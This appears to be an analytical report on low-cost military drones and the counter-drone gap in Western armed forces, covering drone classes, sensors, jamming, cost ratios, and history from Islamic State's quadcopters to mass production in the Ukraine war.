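# Low-cost autonomous drones and the counter-drone gap in Western militaries

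## Small drones and the steps of stopping one

Small drones are uncrewed aircraft that range from hand-launched quadcopters to propeller-driven craft of about 200 kilograms that carry a warhead more than a thousand kilometres. Many consist largely of commercial parts, so small states and armed groups can now buy precise weapons that once required an air force. In Ukraine, drones have become the main weapon at the front. The KSE Institute (2025), a research body of the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates that drones engage 80 to 85 percent of front-line targets, and that Ukrainian drones hit at least 215,000 targets in the summer of 2025. The institute is not neutral, since it wants Washington to build drones jointly with Ukraine, but even half that share would be remarkable. Armies that spent decades preparing to shoot down jets and missiles have not kept pace. The counter-drone gap is the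 shortfall between the drones an opponent can send and those a force can find and stop, repeatedly and at an affordable cost.

The Western militaries facing this gap are those of NATO members and their close partners. The United States matters most among them, and much of the public evidence on budgets and tests is American. European allies describe the same problem. The Royal Air Force's *Layered Defence*, an account of how its ground-defence regiment works, presents drones as a growing danger to bases, aircraft and personnel. Ukraine is a partner outside NATO, and the others are trying to learn mostly from its experience of war.

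### Sizes and types

The Pentagon sorts uncrewed aircraft into five groups by take-off weight, operating altitude and speed. The Pentagon adopted the scheme in 2008 and set some of the boundaries to match civil aviation rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). For example, the 55-pound ceiling of Group 2 is also the civil regulator's limit for a "small" drone.

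| Group | Maximum take-off weight | Usual altitude | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 lb (9 kg) | below 1,200 ft | up to 100 knots | Raven, a hand-launched scout |
| 2 | 55 lb (25 kg) | below 3,500 ft | under 250 knots | ScanEagle |
| 3 | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | below 18,000 ft | under 250 knots | Shadow; by weight, the Shahed-136 |
| 4 | over 1,320 lb | below 18,000 ft | any | Predator |
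| 5 | over 1,320 lb | above 18,000 ft | any | Reaper |

In most American usage, a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds. Counter-drone policy instead counts everything in Groups 1 to 3 as small, because ordinary air defences can deal with Groups 4 and 5. Critics complain that Group 3 is too broad and that the groups do not match NATO's three classes. A drone's group indicates its rough size, but not its price or how much of its mission it can fly without an operator. Those two factors have more effect on how hard it is to stop.

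Three kinds of drone have done most to change the fighting. The quadcopter has four rotors and can hover, which makes it a good flying camera. The most popular one in the trenches of Ukraine in 2024 was the Mavic, a Chinese consumer model that Reuters priced at $1,500 to $3,000. Fried estimates in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that small tactical drones typically reach about 15 kilometres. The US Army wants a reconnaissance drone for each company with a range of at least 10 kilometres and a flight time of at least 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A Mavic can carry little beyond its camera and perhaps a grenade. Every Ukrainian front-line brigade flies heavier multi-rotor bombers, which lift up to 15 kilograms and usually fly at night because they are big enough to spot by day.

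An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and agile, and its pilot steers it using video from its onboard camera, often straight into a target. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers made the first ones of the war in Ukraine in 2022 from commercial racing drones. By 2025 their operators could hit any target within 10 kilometres of the front line, according to the KSE Institute. The Pentagon chose a similar task as a likely test in a planned contest for cheap attack drones, a 10-kilometre strike carrying at least 2 kilograms, DefenseScoop reported. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350 in Ukraine, the Kyiv Independent reported in 2026, while the Pentagon expected to pay $5,000 apiece for its first 30,000 and $2,300 for later batches, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

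One-way attack drones carry a warhead to a target and are destroyed when it explodes. That definition includes an FPV drone that hits a truck, but military usage tends to reserve the term for larger aircraft. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026), for example, one speaker distinguished Group 1 FPV drones from "larger one-way attack drones". The best-known one-way attack drone is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres, a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms, a speed of about 180 kilometres an hour and a cost of $20,000 to $50,000.

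That price is contested. One analyst who examined a captured Shahed in 2022 estimated nearly $80,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* uses $35,000 and considers even that high, because Russian factories had since stripped down the design. One Shahed that Ukrainians shot down had an engine without a starter or a flywheel. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes another class that has emerged between the FPV drone and the Shahed, with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and a price in the thousands of dollars.

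### Finding the drone

To stop any of these, a defender has to detect the drone, track it, identify it as hostile, decide what to do, defeat it, and assess whether the attempt worked. Officers call this sequence a kill chain, and a failure at any step undermines the later ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a Center for a New American Security study, note that crews usually have only minutes to complete all six steps, and that detection is often the hardest.

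Sensors designed for jets have trouble detecting small drones. A small drone flies low, slowly and quietly, and it can hover, dart off and hover again, so a crew may mistake it for a bird or a swaying tree. In *Why militaries well-equipped to fight enemy aircraft and missiles may still struggle*, Baker quotes Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, who says that aircraft and drones place very different demands on a radar that must perform well against both. A drone that flies low enough also stays out of a ground radar's line of sight until it is close.

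Four kinds of sensor can still find a small drone. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, gives useful public figures for them.

Radar has the longest reach, detecting small drones out to about 6 miles (10 kilometres) on a conservative estimate. It transmits radio energy and measures what a drone reflects. The strength of the echo depends on the drone's distance, shape and size and on the radar's frequency, so manufacturers tune counter-drone radars for small objects. They also write special software to follow a drone's erratic flight, which is much harder to predict than a rocket's regular path. Radar's main weakness is that it needs a line of sight. Buildings and trees hide drones, so crews put radars on roofs and raised platforms. A radar also reveals its own position whenever it transmits, which matters far more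 near a front line than at an airfield in Ohio.

Radio detectors transmit nothing. Their antennas scan for the link between a drone and its operator, and software works out whether a signal comes from a drone. Their range is about 2.5 miles, but trees, buildings, and noise from radio stations and other transmitters reduce it. Most Russian and Ukrainian soldiers carry a cheap version, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. These detectors cannot detect drones that send no radio signal, such as a Shahed on a preset route or the fibre-optic and autonomous types that spread from 2024 onwards.

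Cameras are better at confirming a drone than at searching for one. An ordinary camera can pick up a small drone about 2 miles away in good light. A thermal camera works in the dark because it detects heat, but its range is only about 1.3 miles and it needs a clear temperature difference between the drone and its background. Rain, fog and smoke degrade both.

Microphones pick up the noise of a drone's motor. The Congressional Budget Office gives no range for them, and Pettyjohn and Campbell describe it only as short. They cost little and run unattended, but noise from a busy town or a battle interferes with them, and technicians have to retrain the network whenever they move it. Ukraine has still used them effectively by attaching a great many to mobile-phone towers, where they detect the distinctive sound of a Shahed, and commanders then send mobile gun teams to intercept it. This works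 because the Shahed is loud and the towers are fixed. An infantry company on the move faces quieter drones and has no fixed sensors.

### From a dot on a screen to a decision

After detecting a drone, the crew needs a track before they can aim anything at it. A track is a series of successive radar returns that shows where the drone is and where it is going, and it is hard to hold when the drone stops and turns. Defenders therefore hand the target from one sensor to another. A microphone or an antenna detects the drone first, then a radar, or a camera with a laser rangefinder, tracks it.

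Someone must then determine whether the object is a drone and whether it is hostile. Ukraine uses drone radars made by Robin Radar, a Dutch firm that started out detecting birds that might collide with aircraft. Its chief executive, Siete Hamminga, told Baker that operators still have trouble telling birds from drones. Friendly drones are another problem, because both armies in Ukraine fly commercial models and even a clear picture of a drone may not show whose it is. Pettyjohn and Campbell think software that compares data from several sensors could save time at this step.

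The commander then has to decide which weapon to use, at what range, and how much risk to people below is acceptable. The decision is also a legal one, because a commander on home soil may have no right to fire at the drone or jam it.

A crew can defeat the drone by shooting it, ramming it or burning out its electronics, using guns, missiles, interceptor drones, lasers or microwaves. The search for affordable versions of these weapons took up much of 2025 and 2026. The crew can also jam the drone or rely on passive defence, which means shelters, nets, camouflage, decoys and dispersal. A light mesh structure over a hangar costs less than $400,000, according to the Congressional Budget Office, but bad weather can damage it and several drones together can break through. Finally, the crew checks whether the attempt worked and, if it did not, whether there is time for another.

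### How jamming works

Most small drones need radio to receive commands from the operator, send back video, and get their position from satellites. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies with enough power that the receiver can no longer pick out the true signal. According to Reuters, the pilot loses either control of the drone or the video from it, depending on which frequency the jammer hits.

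A defender can attack the link in two ways. A broadband jammer floods the whole range of frequencies that drone radios use, which can affect many drones at once, and friendly equipment as well. A more selective system targets one drone's channel and leaves the rest of the spectrum alone, but it has to stay on that drone until the drone is out of action, and it cannot engage a drone on another frequency in the meantime.

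A drone's programming determines what it does when it loses its link. Typically it flies back to its starting point, goes to some other preset place, or hovers, and the Congressional Budget Office counts any of these as a success for a base's defenders. Some drones fall out of the sky instead. The office also notes that jamming takes time to work, so a drone on a spying mission may finish its work first. Jammers also have limited range. A fixed jammer reaches 1 to 2 miles. A handheld one, which looks like a rifle, reaches about 550 yards, and a soldier has to keep it pointed at the drone.

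Defenders can interfere with the satellite navigation of a drone that flies a preset route with no operator. Jamming the signal pushes the drone off course, and spoofing, which means sending a false signal, can direct it to the wrong place. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. The figure comes from one side in the war and describes its more successful nights. Gerans also carry inertial sensors, which estimate position from the drone's own movement and keep it from straying too far when the satellite signal fails.

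Every sensor and weapon has some weakness, so the usual recommendation is layered defence, which combines several kinds of each to cover one another's gaps. One paper on NATO's land forces, hosted by the Wilson Center, calls this "a basic requirement" for an army and rejects the idea that it can wait for a future force.

### Warning time

Longer sensor range gives defenders more time to respond. A drone flying at 100 miles an hour, slightly slower than a Shahed-136, covers a mile in 36 seconds, so it crosses the 6 miles of radar range in 3.6 minutes and the 2.5 miles of radio-detection range in 1.5 minutes. Russia's newer jet-powered Gerans reach about 300 miles an hour, according to CSIS, which cuts these times to about a third.

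| Equipment | Range | Time at 100 mph | Time at 300 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 6 miles | 3.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Radio detection | 2.5 miles | 1.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Camera in good light | 2 miles | 1.2 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Thermal camera | 1.3 miles | 47 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Fixed jammer | about 1.5 miles | 54 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Handheld jammer | 550 yards | 11 seconds | 4 seconds |

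The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose a base relies on radio detection and a jammer with a reach of 1.5 miles. The drone takes 36 seconds to fly from the edge of detection range to the edge of jamming range, and the crew must track it, identify it and decide whether to jam it in that time if jamming is to start at full reach. With radar, they would have 2.7 minutes. At 300 miles an hour, the 36 seconds become 12. This is why the Congressional Budget Office says detection must reach further than the means of defeat.

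The times measure how long a drone takes to reach the sensor, but its target may be somewhere else. The agency's model base is a square five miles across, so a barracks in the middle has up to another minute and a half at the slower speed, while a hangar beside the fence has no extra time. For a Shahed, the radar figure may well be too low, because 6 miles is the low end of the estimates and the Shahed, at more than three metres, is a little longer than the largest drones the study covers. The radio figure is too high, because a Shahed on a preset route gives the antennas no signal to detect.

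### Six ways to measure the gap

An outsider can check the counter-drone gap by examining detection, cost per kill, magazine depth, coverage, legal authority and speed of adaptation separately. This breakdown is useful because the general claim that drones are cheap and defences are poor is hard to test.

Detection means the share of incoming drones that a force sees early enough to act on. A base with only radio detection cannot detect drones that send no radio signal, however good its jammers are.

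Analysts usually express cost per kill as a cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one drone divided by what the drone cost the attacker. Pettyjohn and Campbell price a rocket at under $20,000 and short-range missiles at $450,000 to $1 million. Against a $35,000 Shahed, one $20,000 rocket gives a ratio of about 0.6, and one missile gives 13 to 29. Against a $500 FPV drone, even the rocket gives a ratio of 40. A serious flaw in the ratio is that it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that an expensive missile can make sense when it protects troops or a ship, but they argue that nobody can keep paying that price against an opponent with many cheap drones.

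Magazine depth is the number of shots a defender has before it must resupply. A force that can afford every shot can still run out during the second wave. Jammers and lasers do not run out of ammunition, but a laser engages one target at a time, so magazine depth here also includes the number of drones a defence can handle at once. The most extensive defence that the Congressional Budget Office modelled for one base has 4 radars, 12 radio systems, 4 interceptor systems and 16 handheld jammers, and the agency says a large enough attack could still overwhelm it.

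Another problem is coverage, meaning how many places and units have any of this equipment. A federal list includes 824 US military installations, and the fullest defence would cost about $74 million for a typical one. Troops on the move are worse off. Pettyjohn and Campbell found in 2025 that the United States had not developed suitable mobile defences for them. No force can achieve complete coverage, and Bronk calls protecting a whole country "just not feasible". A force should instead be judged on whether it has chosen what to protect and then protected it.

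American forces can use a wide range of means against a hostile drone overseas, but their legal authority at home is narrower. A federal statute lets the military disrupt, seize or destroy drones in the United States only around facilities with certain missions, initially nuclear deterrence, missile defence and national security space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025). A commander elsewhere in the country could have a working jammer but no legal authority to use it.

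Speed of adaptation is how quickly a force responds to a change in its opponent's drones. CSIS reports that the Geran's satellite antennas had four elements in mid-2023, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by that March. An antenna with more elements can resist more sources of jamming. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that an American base would keep its counter-drone equipment for four or five years and update the software during that time.

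## Before 2022: air superiority and the first armed hobby drones

The counter-drone gap began as a gap in short-range air defence, which protects troops and bases against low-flying aircraft. During the Cold War the main threat was Soviet attack jets and helicopters, and US Army divisions had their own units to defend against them. The Army gave up most of these units in the early 2000s because it wanted the soldiers for brigades that could fight insurgents. Feickert (2020), in *U.S. Army Short-Range Air Defense Force Structure and Selected Programs*, quotes the Army's explanation that its leaders knew enemy aircraft might threaten ground troops, but accepted the risk because they believed the Air Force could control the sky.

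The US Army had 26 short-range air defence battalions in 2004 and nine in 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Races To Rebuild Short-Range Air Defense* (2017). Two of the nine were regular units, seven belonged to the National Guard, and none was part of a division. They relied largely on the Avenger, a Humvee that carries Stinger heat-seeking missiles. Colonel Douglas White, who managed air defence requirements for the Army, told Breaking Defense that brigades had no air defence sensors of their own, and that the first to spot a drone was usually "the guy on the ground with the binoculars".

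Germany's army went further and disbanded its air defence branch in 2012. The Bundeswehr's *Heeresflugabwehr wird neu aufgestellt* (2024) announced the branch's return. The plan started with one prototype and 18 production vehicles, out of an intended 49, each with a 30-millimetre gun and Stinger missiles. The first battery was due in 2026, and the army had to find the crews without new posts. Germany's larger missile units had begun to shrink much earlier, from about 18,600 soldiers in 1972 to about 10,200 in 1994 (Hartung, *Ein Dach über Europa*, 2022).

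These cuts were reasonable at the time. Neither the Taliban nor the insurgents in Iraq had an air force, so a battalion waiting for enemy jets had nothing to do. In an article summarised by Small Wars Journal's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War* (2026), Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that decades of one-sided wars taught American forces to take control of the air for granted. But fighter jets control the air at the heights where other jets fly, and they do little about a quadcopter a hundred metres above a street.

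The Army started to rebuild its short-range air defences before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though with targets other than small drones in mind. In 2017 it hoped to quadruple its short-range air defence battalions, mainly because Russia had helicopters, jets, cruise missiles and rockets as well as drones. In 2019 air and missile defence ranked fifth among its six priorities for new equipment. The Army named the vehicle it chose the SGT Stout in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Maneuver Short-Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) System* (2026). It carries Stinger missiles and a 30-millimetre cannon. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the cannon fires 200 rounds a minute, too few to produce the dense fire needed against small drones. An older gun that guards bases against rockets and shells fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute.

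### Islamic State's quadcopters

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, flew hobby drones beneath the coalition's jets. For some time it used them for scouting and filming. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, dates the first deaths to October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small munitions on vehicles and people. By that spring it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria.

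General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at one point. The Iraqi advance nearly stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky above, but the troops below could respond to the drones only with rifles and machine guns. Pettyjohn and Campbell report more than 120 drone attacks in two days in October 2016. That figure is hard to reconcile with Rassler's monthly totals for what he calls the peak, and it may include flights that dropped nothing.

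The military estimated that the bombs killed a little more than a dozen people, but they wounded many more. A surgeon in Mosul said in February 2017 that his hospital was treating at least ten drone casualties a day. Islamic State also used drones to correct mortar fire and to guide suicide drivers through the streets by radio or phone. It had none of the infrastructure an air force needs. Rassler traced its purchases of drones and components to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. An Indian website sold one of the drones in August 2016, a user apparently in Britain activated it that November, and investigators recovered it soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq.

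Documents the group left in Mosul show that it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon responded with a $700 million crash programme. Rassler warns that nobody knows the group's total spending, so the two sums do not give a true ratio, but the imbalance is clear.

Jamming was the obvious answer because these drones depended on radio. American forces had spent years jamming the radio signals that set off roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Navy modified some of the jammers to break a drone's command link. In June 2016 the Pentagon gave its first $20 million for the drone problem to the organisation that dealt with roadside bombs. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Mavic, added software that barred its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria.

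Reported sightings of Islamic State drones fell to seven in September 2017. Jamming was only one reason for the decline. That summer American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who, the military said, ran the supply of drones. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July, which deprived the group of factories and launch sites. Rassler also listed weaknesses in the counter-drone equipment. A handheld jammer depends on how quickly its operator reacts, and residents of Mosul said they often could not see or hear the drones. An automatic system protects only the place where it stands, so an attacker can go elsewhere.

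Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that US counter-drone spending passed $11 billion in 2018, but their total includes $2 billion for Patriot, the Army's long-range air defence missile system, and $1.3 billion for ship-launched missiles that intercept ballistic missiles. Equipment designed specifically to counter drones cost far less. In 2017 the Army signed a $16 million contract to develop its main counter-drone system and allocated $57.8 million for Coyote, a small ground-launched interceptor.

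### Abqaiq, September 2019

Early on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil sites, the processing plant at Abqaiq and the oil field at Khurais. The Saudi Defence Ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, according to the Middle East Forum's *Are Air Defense Systems Ready to Confront Drone Swarms?*. One analyst found 17 points of impact at Abqaiq and perhaps only two at Khurais, which suggests that some of the 25 weapons failed or fell short. Those that arrived were accurate, striking all 12 of Abqaiq's 30-metre tanks for separating gas from oil almost in the centre. The damage temporarily cut Saudi crude production by more than half, according to *Saudi attack will prompt a rethink of air defences* (2019).

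Saudi Arabia had one of the most expensive air defences in the region and was expecting attacks. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had sent 1,204 drones and 1,207 missiles and long-range rockets across the border since March 2015, according to a Saudi count cited by the Washington Institute. Saudi Arabia had therefore moved many of its defences to the south-west. Satellite images of Abqaiq suggest that its Patriot battery faced south, according to CSIS. A Patriot radar covers only the sector in front of it.

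The attack came from another direction. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the weapons had come from Iranian territory at the northern end of the Persian Gulf (*U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities*). Arabian Aerospace's *Saudi refines security after drone attacks* notes that the Saudis never proved a launch from Iran. Iran has not claimed to operate the type of cruise missile involved, but the Houthis had displayed one that July. There had been a warning on 14 May, when two long-range drones flew in low from Iraq and struck oil pumping stations.

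The weapons' low altitude mattered as much as their direction, because they flew in below the radar's line of sight. CSIS estimates that even a crew that saw them would have had at most two minutes to identify them and fire. A drone flying at the speed of a Shahed covers about 6 kilometres in that time. Abqaiq had short-range missiles and radar-guided guns for low targets, but they were old and not designed for drones. CSIS concluded that a lack of suitable interceptors was not the main problem.

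### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

The next shock was the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, two former Soviet republics. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September to recover territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that it had lost to Armenian forces in the 1990s, and won in 44 days. Its best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish propeller-driven drone that drops small guided bombs and returns to base. Azerbaijan also had Israeli one-way attack drones, and it sent old biplanes ahead as decoys so that Armenian air defence crews would reveal their positions. Its drones destroyed tanks, artillery and air defence vehicles, and it published video of the strikes almost daily.

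Many analysts concluded that a state of modest means could now buy the air power that had once required a fleet of jets. Nicole Thomas, a civilian official who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first counter-drone strategy, made this point at the strategy's launch, citing Turkey and falling prices (CSIS transcript, *A New Strategy for Countering Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*). Some analysts also wrote that tanks were obsolete.

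The sceptics had good arguments too. Much of Armenia's air defence dated from the Soviet period, its systems did not work together well, and its troops often left vehicles in the open. Unlike artillery shells, drones film their own successes, so the published video exaggerated their share of the damage. Azerbaijani infantry took the town of Shusha, fighting on foot through hills and forest, and Armenia then accepted a ceasefire. On this view, the drones made a ground victory much easier but did not replace the ground forces.

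The war was an imperfect example of the counter-drone gap. At about 650 kilograms, the TB2 is slightly too heavy for Group 3, so stopping it was a job for ordinary air defences, and Armenia's failed. A Western officer could reasonably argue that NATO's fighters would have shot down the TB2s, but this depends on NATO controlling the air, the same assumption that had justified the cuts.

### The joint office and the 2021 strategy

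Major General Sean Gainey, the first director of the Joint Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office, estimated that the American services had spent a couple of billion dollars on counter-drone equipment by 2019. Much of it had gone out quickly to meet urgent requests from the Middle East. Gainey told the CSIS audience that several systems duplicated one another, that some did not work as advertised, and that soldiers were learning to operate too many at once. In November 2019 the defense secretary put the Army in charge of countering small drones for all the services, and the joint office followed in early 2020.

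The Army was chosen because nobody had clear charge of mid-sized drones. The services had left larger drones to air defence specialists and treated Groups 1 and 2 as a problem for base guards. The secretary added Group 3 to the Army's task, which brought in aircraft the size of a Shahed. Gainey said Patriot could engage some of these, but not at a sensible cost.

The joint office treated duplication as the main obstacle. It assessed 40 systems and endorsed eight, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, or 10, according to Gainey. It also had a shared research budget, but the services still bought equipment with their own money, and they had other priorities once the fighting in the Middle East died down. The Army spent about $70 million on defences against small drones in 2020 and 2021, compared with $302 million in 2019 alone. Better-coordinated purchasing did not lead to larger purchases,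 and in 2025 the Pentagon replaced the office with a task force.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Strategy*, published in January 2021, divides drones into hazards, which careless owners fly into the wrong place, and threats, which an enemy sends. It considers three settings: the United States, allied countries that host American forces, and war zones. Since the department could not afford to protect every site, commanders were to assess the risk at each one and equip it accordingly. The strategy calls for common training, common software and closer work with allies, but names no weapons.

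The strategy's weakest assumption was that autonomous drones were a future problem. Gainey explained that the equipment then in service was mainly for drones with a human operator, and was meant to cut the link between the two. He expected autonomous drones and swarms later, and Lacdan (2021), in *Army to lead new DOD strategy against drone attacks*, reports the same warning about swarms that use artificial intelligence. That forecast was right about the direction, but the drones that hit Abqaiq had almost certainly flown a preset route, with no operator's link to cut. The Pentagon cites that attack in the strategy as a sign of what small drones could do. By 2021, drones could already navigate without an operator, but finding and choosing targets without one was still a future problem.

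The office's preferred system for fixed sites combined jamming with radar and an interceptor, and in April 2021 the office planned to test interceptors that would do little damage to people and property below.

A second assumption was that most drones over American bases would be hazards. Thomas hoped that remote identification, a signal that registered drones would broadcast, would let crews ignore legitimate drones and concentrate on the rest. This helps with careless hobbyists, but crews must still work out who is flying a drone that broadcasts nothing, and they gain no new authority to stop it. The strategy acknowledges that existing laws were inhibiting effective defences at home.

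Thomas also expected good defences to deter attacks, but they did not deter the militias that began launching Iranian-made drones at American bases in Iraq and Syria in October 2023.

Gainey's most lasting advice was about passive defence. He told the CSIS audience that no defence would stop everything, and that passive defence could limit the harm from whatever got through. Passive defence required no new technology, and in September 2025 Pettyjohn and Campbell were still urging the Pentagon to use it.

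## 2022 to 2024: mass production in the Ukraine war

Islamic State bought the drones it flew over Mosul from hobby shops, a few at a time. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries began mass-producing cheap armed drones. Ukraine plans to build 7 million drones in 2026, and Russia plans to build more than 7 million FPV drones alone. Russia also launches thousands of long-range Gerans a month, using a design it bought from Iran. Production on this scale is possible because cheap drones need less expensive parts and factories, less operator training and less time to redesign than the precise weapons that only rich states could once produce.

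### Four lower costs

An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, an American online journal. A 155-millimetre shell, the standard NATO calibre, costs several thousand dollars, and the gun that fires it costs millions. At long range an unguided shell can land 100 metres or more from its target, so gunners usually fire many to hit one vehicle, while an FPV pilot steers the drone into it. But shells carry far more explosive, fly in bad weather and cannot be jammed. Ukraine adopted FPV drones partly because it was short of shells, and Just Security calls them a partial solution to that shortage.

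At longer range, the relevant comparison is with the cruise missile. Ratios in Welsch (2026), *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, a newsletter based on a database of Russian strikes, put the price of a Russian cruise missile at about half that of an American Patriot interceptor. RUSI's *Cheap Attack, Expensive Defence* prices the interceptor at roughly $4 million, which implies about $2 million for the missile. CSIS calculates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shaheds for each target it strikes, because a drone costs about $35,000 and fewer than one in ten hit. A Shahed hit therefore costs Russia about a sixth as much as a cruise missile hit, even assuming every missile hits. But a cruise missile's warhead is roughly eight times as heavy, so the saving shrinks or disappears when the Shahed's 50-kilogram charge is too small for the target.

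The difference in production is even larger. Volunteers can assemble FPV drones on a workbench, and Ukraine went from making a few thousand a year to about 3 million in three years. Russia received only 64 Su-34 and Su-35 combat jets during the whole war, according to Ukrainian News (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Geran is harder to produce than an FPV drone but easier than a jet. Russia agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones and the technology, software and equipment to make them. A mid-sized state could afford that, but an armed group could not come close. The work does not need many skilled people, and CSIS notes that the Russian factory uses labourers from Africa.

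Training an FPV pilot usually takes weeks, on simulators and cheap practice drones, while a fighter pilot needs years. An FPV pilot who loses a drone can launch another the same day. But results at the front vary greatly with the pilot's skill, and an army that loses its best FPV pilots cannot replace them in weeks. The first Gerans needed no pilot, because the crew loaded a route before launch.

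Drones differ from missiles most in how quickly manufacturers can redesign them. In November 2023 Ukrainians found a Geran with a 4G modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin, along with two antennas and a portable power bank. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position over Ukraine's own mobile network, so that Russian planners could see where contact ended and route later drones around the air defences there. By June 2025 almost every Geran carried a standard version of the modem, and by the end of that year the factories had moved it inside the body. In September 2024 a Geran came down with a Starlink satellite terminal, an experiment the engineers did not continue. According to CSIS, a drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025 had a satellite receiver installed only a week before.

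By contrast, GMLRS, an American satellite-guided artillery rocket, became less accurate as the war went on. Nearly 70 percent of the rockets Ukraine fired hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports these figures, which Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI researchers. Jamming explains much of the decline at the front. Russia's Geran drones were jammed too, and Russian engineers responded with a series of new antennas. In the United States, according to CSIS, anyone modifying a weapon already in service has to file a formal engineering change proposal, and the safety standards treat commercial parts as a risk. CSIS accepts that most of these rules exist for good reasons.

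Only about a tenth of Ukraine's own strike drones reach their targets in Russia, as the title of Militarnyi's report indicates. Low cost does not make them more likely than rockets to get through, but Ukraine can afford to lose the rest, so they are still worth sending.

### FPV drones by the million

In 2022, volunteers and small workshops in Ukraine built 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones. The state then became the main buyer, and output roughly doubled every year after 2023. Army Recognition's *Ukraine Emerges as World Leader in Drone Technology Driven by Battle-Proven Innovation* (2025) puts the 2024 total at about 2.2 million drones of all types, more than 1.5 million of them FPV. Euromaidan Press's *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports 3 million FPV drones for 2025, and its *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives the totals for all types.

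| Year | Ukraine, FPV drones | Ukraine, all drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | no figure | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | over 1.5 million | 2.2 million | no figure |
| 2025 | about 3 million | at least 4 million | over 4 million (implied) |
| 2026 | capacity for over 8 million | 7 million (plan) | 7.3 million (plan) |

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives the number of drones that Ukraine's factories could make in 2026, while the 7 million figure is the number a deputy defence minister said Ukraine planned to make that year. The factories could evidently build more than the government has ordered, so money is probably a tighter limit than factory capacity. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg estimate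 quoted by Euromaidan Press. Ukraine built that many drones in less than ten days in 2025.

Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) cites Oleksandr Syrsky, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, as the source of the 7.3 million figure. The Ukrainian General Staff said this was 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). That implies about 4.3 million drones in 2025 and growth of 70 percent. Russia's statistics agency recorded average growth of 68 percent in the output of drones and related equipment during 2025, and output in April 2026 was 117 percent higher than a year earlier. These rates cover a broader category, so they are only a partial check, but they make the Ukrainian estimate believable.

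### What the FPV drones hit

Estimates of how much damage drones do are high, but they do not all count the same thing.

Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 percent of Russian army losses to FPV drones, but it gives no method and does not specify whether "losses" means people, vehicles or both. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties, and 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, to tactical drones of every kind. The KSE Institute's figure of 80 to 85 percent is the share of targets that drones engaged, including those they missed. These figures do not contradict one another because they measure different things.

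All of these estimates rely heavily on Ukrainian military reporting, which probably favours drones. An FPV drone films its approach, so the unit can prove a strike, while a shell strike is recorded only if another drone is filming. When several weapons contribute to a kill, such as a mine that stops a tank and an FPV drone that then burns it out, the drone crew has the footage and often gets the credit. Even after a large correction for this bias, drones would still be the biggest single cause of Russian losses.

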